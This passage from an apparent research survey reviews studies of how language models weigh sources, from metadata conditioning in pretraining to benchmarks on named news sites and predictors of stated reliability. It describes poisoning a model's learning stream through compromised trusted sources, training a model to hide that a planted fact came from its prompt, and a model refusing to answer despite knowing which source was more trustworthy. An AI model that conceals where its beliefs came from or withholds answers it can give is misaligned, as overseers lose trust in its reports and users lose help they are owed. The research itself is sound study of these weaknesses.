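A meaningless string such as rvdoqh made Pythia learn less from a definition, while a plain statement that a document is false had almost no effect on Llama 3.3. This may be because the string had appeared with false definitions that other training documents contradicted, whereas no other training document contradicted the claims below the warnings.

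The control experiment with "is" and "is not" suggests the same conclusion. Those words also had a meaning but no track record, and they had a narrower effect than the tags.

The two kinds of experiment also differ in how much text supports each claim. Each new claim in the tag experiment appeared in a single short definition, whereas Slocum and colleagues supported one claim with 40,000 varied documents. The tags had a small effect, which might disappear with that much repetition.

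So the results are compatible, and together they suggest that models learn to discount a marker more from its record than from its meaning. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. An experimenter could train a model on documents that make a thousand different claims, all with the same warning, along with other documents that show those claims to be false. The experimenter could then train the model on a new claim with that warning. If the model didn't come to believe the new claim, the warning's earlier failure would be due to its lack of a record.

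### Training a model to trust a marked part of the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger ran nearly the reverse of this experiment. They wanted a single model that would believe whatever they wrote in a marked "facts" field in its system prompt, so they would not have to finetune again for each belief.

They generated several hundred documents for each of about 1,000 false facts and finetuned Qwen3-8B on them. The field before each document contained the fact the document assumed. They computed the training loss only on the document, so the model learned to use the field but not to write it. They also included documents about true facts, so the model wouldn't learn to treat the field as a sign of falsehood, and ordinary conversations in which the field was empty or irrelevant.

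Before this training, Qwen3-8B often relied on a false fact in the field but said where it came from, which Sutradhar and Roger count as a failure. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the original model relied on the fact without citing the prompt only 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The variety of facts mattered more than the amount of text about each one. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, the model relied on a new fact, with or without citing the prompt, in 44% of answers with one document per fact and 57% with 500. This fits the idea that a marker gains influence through a record of being correct. The field had correctly indicated the content of the next document for many facts, and the model extended this pattern to new ones.

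With small training steps, the model believed a false fact only when the field contained it. With steps two or four times as large, it also came to believe the facts when the field was absent. A training setting unrelated to the source can therefore affect whether a model believes a fact in general or only when the field contains it.

The beliefs were weaker than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning. The model abandoned them more often when a user objected, particularly if they were egregious or concerned events after its training data ended. Sutradhar and Roger reduced the model's tendency to cite the prompt by rewarding answers that relied on the fact without mentioning it, but this may only have taught the model to hide where the fact came from. They also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal activity. A false fact in the field triggered such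 words in the original model but not in the finetuned ones, which is some evidence that the finetuned models were doing more than complying outwardly.

A model like this can't discount a bad source that writes in the field, so anyone with access to the field could make it recommend marrowleaf tea. Sutradhar and Roger regard the method as a research tool and don't recommend it for models in public use.

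### Deciding which claims to learn

Developers can also keep doubtful claims out of training. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) studied a model that keeps learning from a stream of claims, as a university assistant might learn about new rules from its users. Some methods select the claims that are most surprising to the model, which is risky because a lie about what the model has already learned is always surprising. Small models (1.5 to 3 billion weights) trained this way absorbed nearly all such lies.

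Metales and Grabenheinrich added checks that a claim must pass before the model trains on it. First, a judge, which in most of the experiments was a simulation that was right 90% of the time, has to approve the claim. The system also compares the claim with the original model's own answer, using

*gap* = *S*(claim) − *S*(own answer),

where *S* is the average of −log *p* over the tokens. It holds back any claim with a gap of 6 or more, which means that the claim's tokens are typically about 400 times less probable than those of the model's own answer.

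The comparison only detects contradictions, so it can't distinguish lies about known facts from true news that those facts have changed, such as the appointment of a new office-holder. The system therefore accepts a contradictory claim if a trusted source also makes it.

In the main test, 30% of the new facts and lies in the stream were lies, and trusted sources covered half of the claims. With the judge alone, the smallest model learned 90% of the true updates, and 44 of every 1,000 claims it trained on were lies. Adding the comparison reduced the lies to 32 per 1,000 but also reduced the share of updates learned to 24%. Adding the trusted sources as well reduced the lies to 24 per 1,000 and raised the share of updates learned to 62%.

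These results assume that an attacker can't tamper with the trusted sources. Because a trusted source bypasses the other checks, a compromised one does more harm than no source at all. When the researchers planted a matching source for 30% of the lies about known facts, the number of lies rose to 65 per 1,000, compared with 41 for the judge alone in the same runs. The model ended up believing 29% of the lies about known facts instead of 8%.

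Real language models were stricter judges than the simulation. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 99% of true new facts that came with a source and none that came without one. But it accepted only 30% of true updates that came with a source, even though its prompt stated that the source was correct. It seems to have relied more on its own outdated knowledge than on the source.

Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest that future systems should require confirmation from several independent sources, and count sources that copy one another as one. Their current system has no way to downgrade a trusted source, so if that source supports ten lies, the system accepts its eleventh claim as easily as the first.

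## Pretraining with the source named at the top of each document

Nearly every web page comes with the address of the site that published it, so adding a source label, unlike adding a warning, doesn't require anyone to judge the document. Developers usually discard the address before pretraining. In metadata conditioning, they put the address or some other label at the start of each document. The label doesn't indicate whether the site is reliable. Researchers have mostly used this method to make training more efficient and to control what models write. It matters for source reputation because it gives the model the publisher's name along with every claim, which the model would need in order to learn which publishers tend to be wrong.

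### What the name changes

An ordinary model learns how probable a text is, and a model trained with metadata conditioning learns how probable a text is given its source. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the difference with a collection that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, the model has to infer the source from the text so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources *f*:

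*p*(next token | text) = Σ *p*(next token | text, *f*) × *p*(*f* | text).

With a label, the second factor drops out, because the model no longer has to guess.

Suppose 30% of the text about marrowleaf tea comes from the health website and 70% from medical journals. The claim that the tea lowers blood pressure appears in 90% of the website's articles and 10% of the journals' articles. A model trained without source labels should give the claim a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. A model trained with them should give it 0.9 after the website's name and 0.1 after a journal's.

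Naming the source could keep the website's claims apart from the model's general knowledge. When an unlabelled model trains on one of the website's articles, its probability of 0.34 for the claim is too low for that text, so the training step makes the claim more probable wherever the tea comes up. A labelled model can predict the article by learning that this particular site makes the claim, without changing its predictions for the journals. Unlike a warning above a single false story, the label also helps the model predict the text, cutting the penalty on the website's claim from −log 0.34, or about 1.08, to −log 0.9, or about 0.11.

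But naming the source helps the model only when sources disagree. If this website is the only one that has ever written about marrowleaf, its name helps as little as a warning label does. To discount the site's claim about the tea, the model would have to notice that other publishers contradict the site on other subjects, and generalize from that.

Users also rarely name a source when they ask a question, so the model averages over possible sources again. If the question is in the website's chatty style, and the model infers with probability 0.8 that the source is the website, the claim's probability rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Castillo and colleagues describe the same danger with Reddit, where a few typical sentences can make a model trained without source labels continue in the same style.

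### Addresses for most of training, plain text at the end

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known version of the method, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. Their motivating example is Tim Cook of Apple, who appears on the web in both serious biographies and jokes about his surname. Ordinary pretraining treats both as the same kind of text.

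For the first 90% of training, MeCo puts the site's domain name above each document. The loss covers only the document, so the model learns to use the name without learning to predict it. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, the model trains on documents without the domain name.

The cooldown is included because a model trained only on documents with addresses does badly on prompts without one. Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion weights on 160 billion tokens and averaged their scores over ten standard tests, mostly of general knowledge and common sense. On prompts without an address, the model trained with addresses throughout scored 50.3, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Leaving the address off 10% of the documents, mixed in from the start, raised the score to 56.4, and saving those documents for a cooldown at the end raised it to 56.7.

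An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo saved a third of the data. MeCo also helped at the other sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion weights, and on two other collections of web text. However, the gain is only one point and comes from a single run of each model. Scores fell on three of the ten tests, and the MeCo model was no better than the ordinary one at predicting plain text.

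One of the ten tests was *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where the score rose from 35.2 to 38.5. An ordinary model scored 37.8 after training on more data, and so did one trained on a better selection of documents. Most of the improvement therefore seems to be what any better-trained model would show, rather than a result of the model learning from named sources to resist the bad ones.

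Other variations suggest that the benefit has little to do with reputation. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average score was still 56.7. The meaning of the names evidently didn't matter, as long as the labels showed which documents belonged together. Short topic labels written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well (56.6), though they don't indicate who published a document.

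Random strings could still acquire a reputation, as the tags in the finetuning experiments did. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, or may just organise what it learns better, without tracking which groups are good. They leave open which explanation is right, and only the first would have much to do with trust.

If a bad site's articles are included in the cooldown, they appear without the site's name, and the model can learn the claim about marrowleaf as it would from any other text. A developer who distrusted the site could keep its articles in the labelled stage and leave them out of the cooldown. The model would still learn what the site claims, but its training without labels would use only text from better publishers. This experiment would be easy to run, since only the choice of documents for the last 10% of training would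 change.

### An address in front of a question

After the cooldown, a web address in the prompt still affects a MeCo model's answers. Gao and colleagues put two real addresses in front of multiple-choice questions on school science and everyday knowledge. One belonged to 4chan, an anonymous image board known for offensive posts, and the other to Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

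| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Gao and colleagues also made up a suitable web address for each of their ten tests, such as one for a fact-quiz site, without trying alternatives. With five worked examples in the prompt, these addresses raised the MeCo model's average score by 0.5 points and the ordinary model's by 0.1. In another experiment, both models wrote 4,096 passages from scratch. Starting from Wikipedia's address made both models' passages less toxic, and the effect was larger for MeCo.

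These results show that the model recognises kinds of sites, but it then imitates them, including their mistakes. The health website's address should therefore make a MeCo model *more* likely to recommend marrowleaf tea.

The user can get better answers by naming a better source, but this relies on the user to judge the sources. An invented address has no track record, so the model must be reacting to words in it like "fact" and "quiz". Any dishonest publisher can easily mislead the model by putting such words in its own address.

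### When the prompt is too short to reveal the source

The equation for a model without labels has two parts that the model must learn: what each source writes and which source the text comes from. Labels make the first easier to learn but give the model much less practice at the second. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters, using fully controlled artificial languages.

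Each of their texts starts as a single symbol. In every round, a rule replaces each symbol with two or three new ones, and after five rounds the text is finished. Each round uses one of two sets of rules, chosen at random, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The label lists the sets of rules used in the first round, the first three or all five. Half of the training texts had such a label, and half had blanks in its place.

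Higuchi and colleagues then gave the models the beginning of a text, without a label, and had them complete it. A completion counted as correct if the rules could have produced the whole text.

| Rounds labelled in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
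| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

The models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when given only five symbols, because they had not yet inferred which rules were in use. Probes of their internal activity at that point identified the rules no better than chance, while probes of the model trained without labels did somewhat better. By 50 or 100 symbols, the difference had largely disappeared.

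The benefit with longer prompts is smaller than the harm with short ones, and it depends on how much information the labels contain. Labels for one or three rounds added about two to six points at 25 and 50 symbols, while labels for all five rounds were never clearly better than no labels. Higuchi and colleagues therefore advise against labels that contain much more than the model could infer from a typical prompt.

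It is puzzling that the labelled models wrote worse completions, because all the models were equally good at predicting the next symbol of an unlabelled text, even at the fifth position, and a model writes a completion by repeatedly predicting the next symbol. Perhaps the labelled models made errors that were too small to affect the average penalty but serious enough to spoil a whole text.

If real sources behave like these grammars, metadata conditioning could make a model worse at spotting an unreliable writer who isn't named. This probably wouldn't affect a user who pastes in a whole article from the health website without its address, because the article contains plenty of clues. But if the user pastes in only one sentence, the model might not be able to tell whether a quack or a doctor wrote it. The web is much messier than 32 tidy grammars, so the result may not carry over.

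### Which labels help, and where to put them

Tests on real text show a similar dependence on prompt length. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) pretrained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They labeled 90% of the documents and mixed the unlabeled 10% in throughout. With five worked examples in each prompt, the model trained with full web addresses averaged 47.8 on nine tests, against 46.7 for an ordinary model. With no examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The model trained with addresses matched the ordinary model's five-example score after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

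Neither a rating of each document's educational quality nor a label for its topic and format sped up training. When Fan and colleagues added the quality rating to the web address, the address no longer helped. They also failed to reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because they used different data and tests. Their version scored 46.7, the same as ordinary training. Naming sources therefore helps in some settings, but the benefit is easily lost.

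They also tried exaggerating a label's effect. The model scores every possible next token twice, once with the label (*s*₁) and once without it (*s*₀), and then writes according to

*s*₀ + *γ*(*s*₁ − *s*₀).

The label has no effect when *γ* = 0 and its normal effect when *γ* = 1. Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5. In principle, a negative *γ* would push the text away from what a named source would write. That would treat the source's claims as evidence for the opposite, rather than ignoring them. Setting *γ* to 0 doesn't ignore the source either, because the unlabelled prediction already contains whatever the model learned from it.

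*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that quality ratings do help if they are fine enough. It replaced ratings of 3, 4 or 5 with two-digit ones from about 25 to 50. The model then needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion, the same saving as with web addresses. Detailed topic descriptions saved 20 billion tokens, and coarse ones saved nothing. The ratings came from a program trained on another language model's judgements. They measure how educational a page is, so a clear page about an imaginary property of marrowleaf might score well.

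The same researchers split the address into parts. The full address raised the average score by 1.0 point. The domain name alone, which identifies the publisher, raised it by 0.5, and the rest of the address, which often describes the page's subject, raised it by 0.2. So at most about half of the benefit came from knowing the publisher. Putting the same five tokens in front of every document raised the score by 0.4. Although these tokens were meaningless, the model seemed to use them to sort documents by quality.

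The label can also go at the end of the document, where predicting it trains the model to recognise what kind of document it has just processed. Placing the label there saved at most 20% of the training tokens. Detailed topics worked best, while addresses barely raised the test scores.

For source reputation, the more interesting result is that the addresses changed the models' internal activity. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues trained probes on this activity to identify which of 13 *Guardian* journalists had written an article and to predict a page's quality rating. The probes did better on models trained with addresses than on an ordinary model, even though the test documents came without addresses. This is compatible with the grammar study, because the probes had up to 100 tokens of each document to work with, which is plenty by that study's standards. Naming sources in pretraining apparently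 helps a model recognise writers later, at least when it has enough of their text.

Developers have begun to use the method in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes labels that give each document's content type, language, domain and source. The model first learned to predict both the label and the document, and later only the document. *MAPLE* (2026) pretrains small models on news articles with or without the publisher's address, country and continent, and tests each model with and without this information in the prompt. This design separates the effect of labels in pretraining from their effect in the prompt, which a study of discounting would also need to do.

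### Useful facts and junk

The suggestion that models might learn to favor good sources goes back to Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), whose *Physics of Language Models* measures how many facts a model can store. They pretrained models on invented biographies with facts such as a birthday, a university and an employer, then used the models' accuracy to calculate how many bits of information the models had retained. A model stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per weight when each appeared 100 times.

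They then diluted the biographies with others drawn from a pool of 100 million people. The original biographies, which they called useful data, made up one-eighth of the tokens, and the added ones, which they called junk, made up the rest. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, which made training eight times longer. The people in the junk data appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. Even so, the amount of useful information the model stored fell by a factor of up to 20.

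A special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Each biography contains about 48 bits, not counting the person's name.

| Training text, 100 meetings per useful fact | Bits stored per weight | Useful people remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 1 | 2 million |
| One-eighth useful, no marker | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| One-eighth useful, with marker | 0.5 | 1 million |

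More repetition also helped. Without the marker, 300 exposures per fact cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 3, and 1,000 exposures cut it to 1.3. With the marker, 300 exposures were enough to remove the loss.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that if every web page began with its domain name, a model would identify the knowledge-rich sites on its own and learn more from them. In their experiment, a model learned more from marked documents than from the rest, although nothing in the training text indicated that the marker was a good sign. But the experiment had only one marker and two groups of documents, while the web has millions of sites of mixed quality. The effect also appeared when they marked the junk documents instead, so it depended on the model having some way to tell the groups apart.

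The same procedure generated the useful people and the junk people, so "useful" here does not mean true. The only difference is that the useful ones recur. When Allen-Zhu and Li drew the junk from just 1,000 people, whose biographies therefore appeared often, it did no harm.

The health website could count as useful by this standard. If it repeats on hundreds of pages that marrowleaf lowers blood pressure, a model might learn that text with this site's name is worth storing. A careful archive that records each fact once would look like junk. Naming sources could therefore make a model learn more from a source that keeps repeating false claims, unless other documents contradict those claims often enough to outweigh the repetition.

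### Teaching a model to say where it learned something

To reassess old claims, a model has to know which of them came from the discredited source. Khalifa and colleagues tried to teach models where claims came from by adding a short stage after ordinary pretraining. In this stage, each document carried an identifier so that the model could learn to cite the document behind an answer. They tried putting the identifier at the beginning, at the end and repeatedly throughout the text.

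*DebugLM* tags training examples by dataset rather than by document, and does so in finetuning and reinforcement learning (training on scored answers) rather than pretraining. It used five datasets, including medical conversations, facts about invented authors, and *TruthfulQA*. Each example appeared in an ordinary version and in one that began with a debug token and ended with the dataset's tag. After training, when a question began with the debug token, the model answered it and then named a dataset.

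On new questions, two models with 8 billion weights named the right dataset about 96% of the time. They could have done this without remembering the source, because medical conversations don't resemble facts about invented authors, and a model can name the dataset from the subject alone. A separate, much smaller program that only sorted finished answers by dataset was right about 98% of the time.

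*DebugLM* includes a test meant to rule this out. When the models had to answer with a single letter, they still named the right dataset, while some of the outside methods became much less accurate because one letter gives them almost nothing to match. But the models could see the question, which reveals the subject.

In a harder test, however, the models had to answer questions that combined facts from two separately tagged sources. They named both sources over 99% of the time, though the scoring was generous, since a source counted as named if its tag appeared in any of ten attempts. They answered only 30% of the questions correctly in one case and 21% in the other, so they could evidently name where an answer should come from without knowing the answer.

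The tags also let developers act on a bad source. *DebugLM* trained the models to refuse a question if the prompt contained the tag of the dataset the question belonged to. The models refused nearly all such questions and almost no others. A developer who finds out that one dataset is harmful can therefore add its tag to the prompt, which is quick and needs no retraining.

This is a crude way to discount a source. A person who loses faith in the health website gives its claims less weight but is still willing to discuss blood pressure. The five datasets also covered largely separate subjects. If the website and a medical journal both wrote about blood pressure, the model would have to distinguish what it learned from each, and a tag that tracks the subject rather than the source wouldn't help. The paper acknowledges that extending the method from a few datasets to millions of overlapping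 sources remains an open problem.

Still, a model that could reliably identify the source of an old claim could check that source against a current list of discredited sites before answering. It would need to attribute individual claims, and neither the identifiers nor the tags were used for that.

### Speakers who are usually right or usually wrong

Most of this work did not control whether the named sources told the truth, but the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues did. They trained a small model on equations that each began with the name of the speaker, which is a small-scale form of metadata conditioning. Truthful speakers used an operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful speakers at most 20% of the time.

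The model could predict how speakers would use an unfamiliar operator, and it also developed a more general signal of reliability. Joshi and colleagues trained probes on half of the operators to detect whether the model was about to give a true answer, then tested them on the other half. The probes did better when the same speakers were truthful about every operator than when each speaker was truthful about different operators.

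The experiment also gives some evidence that a name can keep false claims separate from true ones, since the model still computed the true answer when continuing an untruthful speaker's text. But truthful speakers had used the same operator elsewhere in the training text, so the model could have learned the truth from them. The equivalent for marrowleaf would be that medical journals had also written about it.

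To test uncontested claims, researchers could instead add an operator that only untruthful speakers use, and then ask the model what a truthful speaker would write. A model that believes whatever it has learned would give the untruthful speakers' answer. One that discounts those speakers would be unsure, or might even favor the other meaning, since each operator has only two. To test whether the model revises a belief after its source is discredited, they could hold back the equations that expose the untruthful speakers until the model has learned the new operator. Models this small take little compute to train, so researchers could run both versions many times before trying anything similar with named websites.

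## Prompts that name a source or state how often it is right

When a prompt names the source of a claim, the model doesn't have to recall where the claim came from. If the prompt says that the health website recommends marrowleaf tea, the model only has to judge the site and use that judgement in its answer. This should be much easier than discounting a source during training, but models often fail to discount sources they can identify as unreliable.

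### Claims from real news sites

The largest test of named sources is Learn2Discern, by Ashkinaze and colleagues. It combines 4,248 questions with numerical answers and 132 real news sites, whose reliability scores merge several existing sets of ratings. The researchers chose 22 sites for each combination of reliability (high or low) and popularity (high, medium or low) to separate the effects of the two. They ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models: seven OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two versions of Gemini Flash, and three open models (Mixtral and two sizes of Qwen2.5).

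One trial might go as follows, with invented figures. The experimenters ask how many pupils Angola had per teacher in 1984, and the model answers 50. The right answer is 40. The experimenters multiply 40 by one of five factors (1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3), here 1/2, then tell the model that a certain news site said 20 and ask the question again. If the model now answers 35, its answer has moved by 15. The answer should move less if the site is less reliable.

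Over many trials, source discernment is

*ρ*(|*P*₁ − *P*₂|, *R*),

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the model's first and second answers, *R* is the site's reliability score and *ρ* is the rank correlation. The result would be 1 if a more reliable site always moved the answer further, and 0 if reliability made no difference.

The 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. When the same claim came from two sites, the more reliable one moved the answer further 51% or 52% of the time. Neither popularity nor reliability mattered much, though popularity mattered about twice as much, with a correlation of 0.07 against 0.03.

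The test slightly understates the models' ability because it counts two answers that move equally far as a tie, and in almost half of all trials the answer didn't change at all. But even if half of the comparisons were ties, the more reliable site would have won only about 54% of the rest. It is also debatable how well a newspaper's general reliability predicts the accuracy of its figures on Angolan schools. Most people seem to think reliability should matter, since 96% of the 144 American chatbot users who answered the final version of a survey question agreed that a chatbot should adjust its answer more for a reliable source.

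Newer and larger models were better at moving further when the claim was closer to the truth than their own answer, but they were not consistently better at taking the source into account. GPT-4o scored 0.06 on sources, twice as much as GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-5 scored only 0.03. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can judge whether a claim is plausible by reasoning well, but to judge a site it needs to know about that site, and training may not reliably provide that knowledge.

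A model might also have doubted that the site said what the user reported. To check this, the researchers told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that they had verified the site's statement in a web search, or presented the claim as a search result. Neither change made a detectable difference.

### Judging a source and using the judgement

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether the models misjudged the sites or ignored their own judgements. They had the models rate each site from 0 to 1 and then answer again, with an instruction to change their answers more for reliable sites. The ratings correlated with the official scores at 0.41, so the models had some idea of which sites were good. Source discernment rose to 0.09 when measured with the official scores, and was 0.46 when the researchers used each model's own ratings instead.

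So the models misjudge many sites, and correcting their ratings would help. The researchers also conclude that the models often fail to apply their ratings, because the score of 0.46 is well below 1. This conclusion is less certain, because even a model that applied its ratings perfectly would score below 1. How far an answer should move also depends on how far the claim is from the first answer, which varies greatly between questions.

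Other instructions had more mixed effects. Describing the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment but made models abandon correct answers more often. Step-by-step reasoning helped them tell better claims from worse ones. Asking them to check whether their first answer was right helped them keep correct answers. For a user asking about marrowleaf tea, the most useful instruction is probably to rate the health website first and then answer.

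### A ranking that repetition can overturn

Models discriminate more clearly between types of source than between individual news sites. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as the person's profession, and each came from a different invented source. The researchers measured

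preference = *P*(*A* | sources named) − *P*(*A* | sources not named),

where *P*(*A*) is the probability that the model chooses the first table's version. They averaged this over 7,440 pairs of tables, with each pair in both orders.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second. All the models favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

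A model's stated opinion of a source did not always match its behaviour. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the answer usually favoured the same source as the model's choices between tables, and did so more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, the answer significantly favoured the other source.

The ranking was also easy to overturn. When a prompt contained one table from a government agency and two identical copies of a social media user's table, every model favoured the social media user. The second copy shifted the preference towards the user by about 30 percentage points on average. Attributing the two copies to different users shifted it by 34 points. But when the prompt contained only one copy, with both users' names above it, the shift was 6 points and the models still favoured the government agency.

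The models responded to how many copies of a claim they saw and almost ignored how many independent sources made it. A rational reader would do nearly the opposite, because a claim gains support when another independent source agrees, not when the same source repeats it. If a search returns five pages that repeat the health website's article and one page from a medical authority that contradicts it, a model might believe the article.

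Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the ranking. Finetuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model did without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%, even for source types not used in the finetuning.

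### A bad source alone and a bad source with a rival

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, used whole documents instead of single claims. GPT-4o wrote articles about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of particular websites, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan. Each prompt contained one or two of these articles with their web addresses, some irrelevant web pages, and an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources. The test has three tasks:

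- answer a question when only an untrustworthy article contains the answer, where the right response is "I don't know";
- answer a question on which a good and a bad article disagree;
- summarise a subject from a good and a bad article without using the bad one.

The table shows the error rates when the bad article came from 4chan and the good one, if there was one, from Britannica.

| Model | Bad article only | Articles disagree | Summary |
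|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 18% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 3% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 1% | 24% |
| o3 | 99% | 1% | 41% |

As in the finetuning experiments, a source's quality mattered much more when a better source contradicted it. For example, o3 almost always preferred Britannica to 4chan, but when only 4chan had an answer, o3 repeated it 99% of the time. A model that recommends the zinc spray may therefore rate the website as unreliable but have no other source to use.

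The three models that reason at length before answering (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3) did best when the articles disagreed. Reasoning helped less with summaries, sometimes because a model did not apply the warnings it had written in its reasoning. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote early in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, but its final summary still mentioned the "Climate Resilience Grant Program", which only the fan fiction had described.

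Some of the errors are less serious than they appear, because the model was overcautious rather than misled. In another version of the test, real news articles from Reuters and from unreliable outlets contained conflicting versions of an invented detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the Reuters answer 24% of the time, but nearly always because it refused to choose. It typically explained that the articles conflicted and that Reuters was more trustworthy, but then answered that it didn't know.

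### Sources with a stated reliability

A prompt can also state how often a source is right, so the model doesn't need to know the source. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They asked each question once on its own and once with a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X", where X was a wrong answer. The models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. The table shows how often the models switched to X on questions they had first answered correctly.

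| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma's 58.6% may look like gullibility, but only the experimenters knew that X was wrong. Suppose a question has ten options and the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.5, which is realistic because these models answered between 43% and 59% of the questions correctly. It divides the other 0.5 evenly, so X starts at about 0.056. If the source's errors are also spread evenly, the odds in favour of X over the model's own answer become

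(0.056 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.011) ≈ 9.

The model should switch. If the source is right 50% of the time, the odds are even, and if it is right 20% of the time, they are 4 to 1 in favor of the model's own answer. A model that was 95% sure of its answer should keep it in all three cases.

Gemma therefore behaved roughly like a sensible reader who is sure of some answers and unsure of others. GPT-5.4 rarely followed a bad source, but it barely responded to a good one either. Qwen3 followed all three sources about equally, regardless of their stated accuracy. The smallest differences in the table may be noise, because the study didn't measure how often a model would switch to X without any such sentence.

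Calling a source an expert can influence a model more than stating that the source is usually right. When the prompt said that "a subject expert" had chosen X, Gemma switched 66% of the time and GPT-5.4 17%, and both switched more often than they did for a source described as right 90% of the time. Across all four models, the switch rate was 41% for the expert and 12.5% for a majority of people who had seen the question.

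### Sources declared useless, always wrong or hostile

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, with Bayes' rule. The prompt told them that a predictor was right with probability *r*, that it otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random, and which option it had chosen. Such a predictor names an option with probability *r* if that option is right, and (1 − *r*)/3 if another option is. Its choice should therefore multiply the option's odds by

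3*r* / (1 − *r*).

At *r* = 25% this is 1, so the prediction should change nothing. Below 25% the option should become less likely.

The researchers let the models reason and ran each question hundreds of times to estimate the probability of each answer. The table shows the factor by which the odds typically rose, calculated from the average results.

| Stated reliability | Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
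|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27.1 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54.0 |
| 100% | unlimited | 8.2 | 81.9 |

Both models became more likely to choose an option after a predictor that was never right had chosen it. Gemma chose such options 73% of the time, up from 49% without the prediction. But it chose the option of a predictor that was always right only 78% of the time, so its problem was less that it trusted predictors too much than that it barely adjusted for their stated accuracy. Qwen adjusted more and was close to Bayes' rule when the stated accuracy was 95%, but it gave far too much weight to poor predictors.

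People make a similar but smaller mistake. In the slot-machine experiment, reports from an agent that lied half the time had about a sixth of the influence of truthful ones. On a comparable logarithmic scale, the useless predictor had about 60% of the perfect one's influence on Qwen and 75% on Gemma.

Describing the source as hostile reduced its influence more than stating a low accuracy rate, but a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised an option's odds by a factor of about 1.5. A suggestion from the user's dog raised them by a factor of at least 7. When the researchers placed suggestions from a professor or a dog inside a mock web page, a warning not to trust the page reduced their influence but didn't remove it.

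The models could move away from an option. When a professor said that the answer was *not* X, the odds of X fell by a factor of about 4 in Gemma and 22 in Qwen. But the models failed to infer that when a source that is always wrong chooses X, the answer is also not X.

Training that rewards models for agreeing with suggestions could cause this. In an artificial task, Guo and colleagues rewarded a tiny model for following hints from both an informative source and a useless one. The model learned to follow the useless source too, though it still followed the informative one more. Nobody knows whether the real models learned the behavior this way.

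### Giving in to the user or weighing evidence

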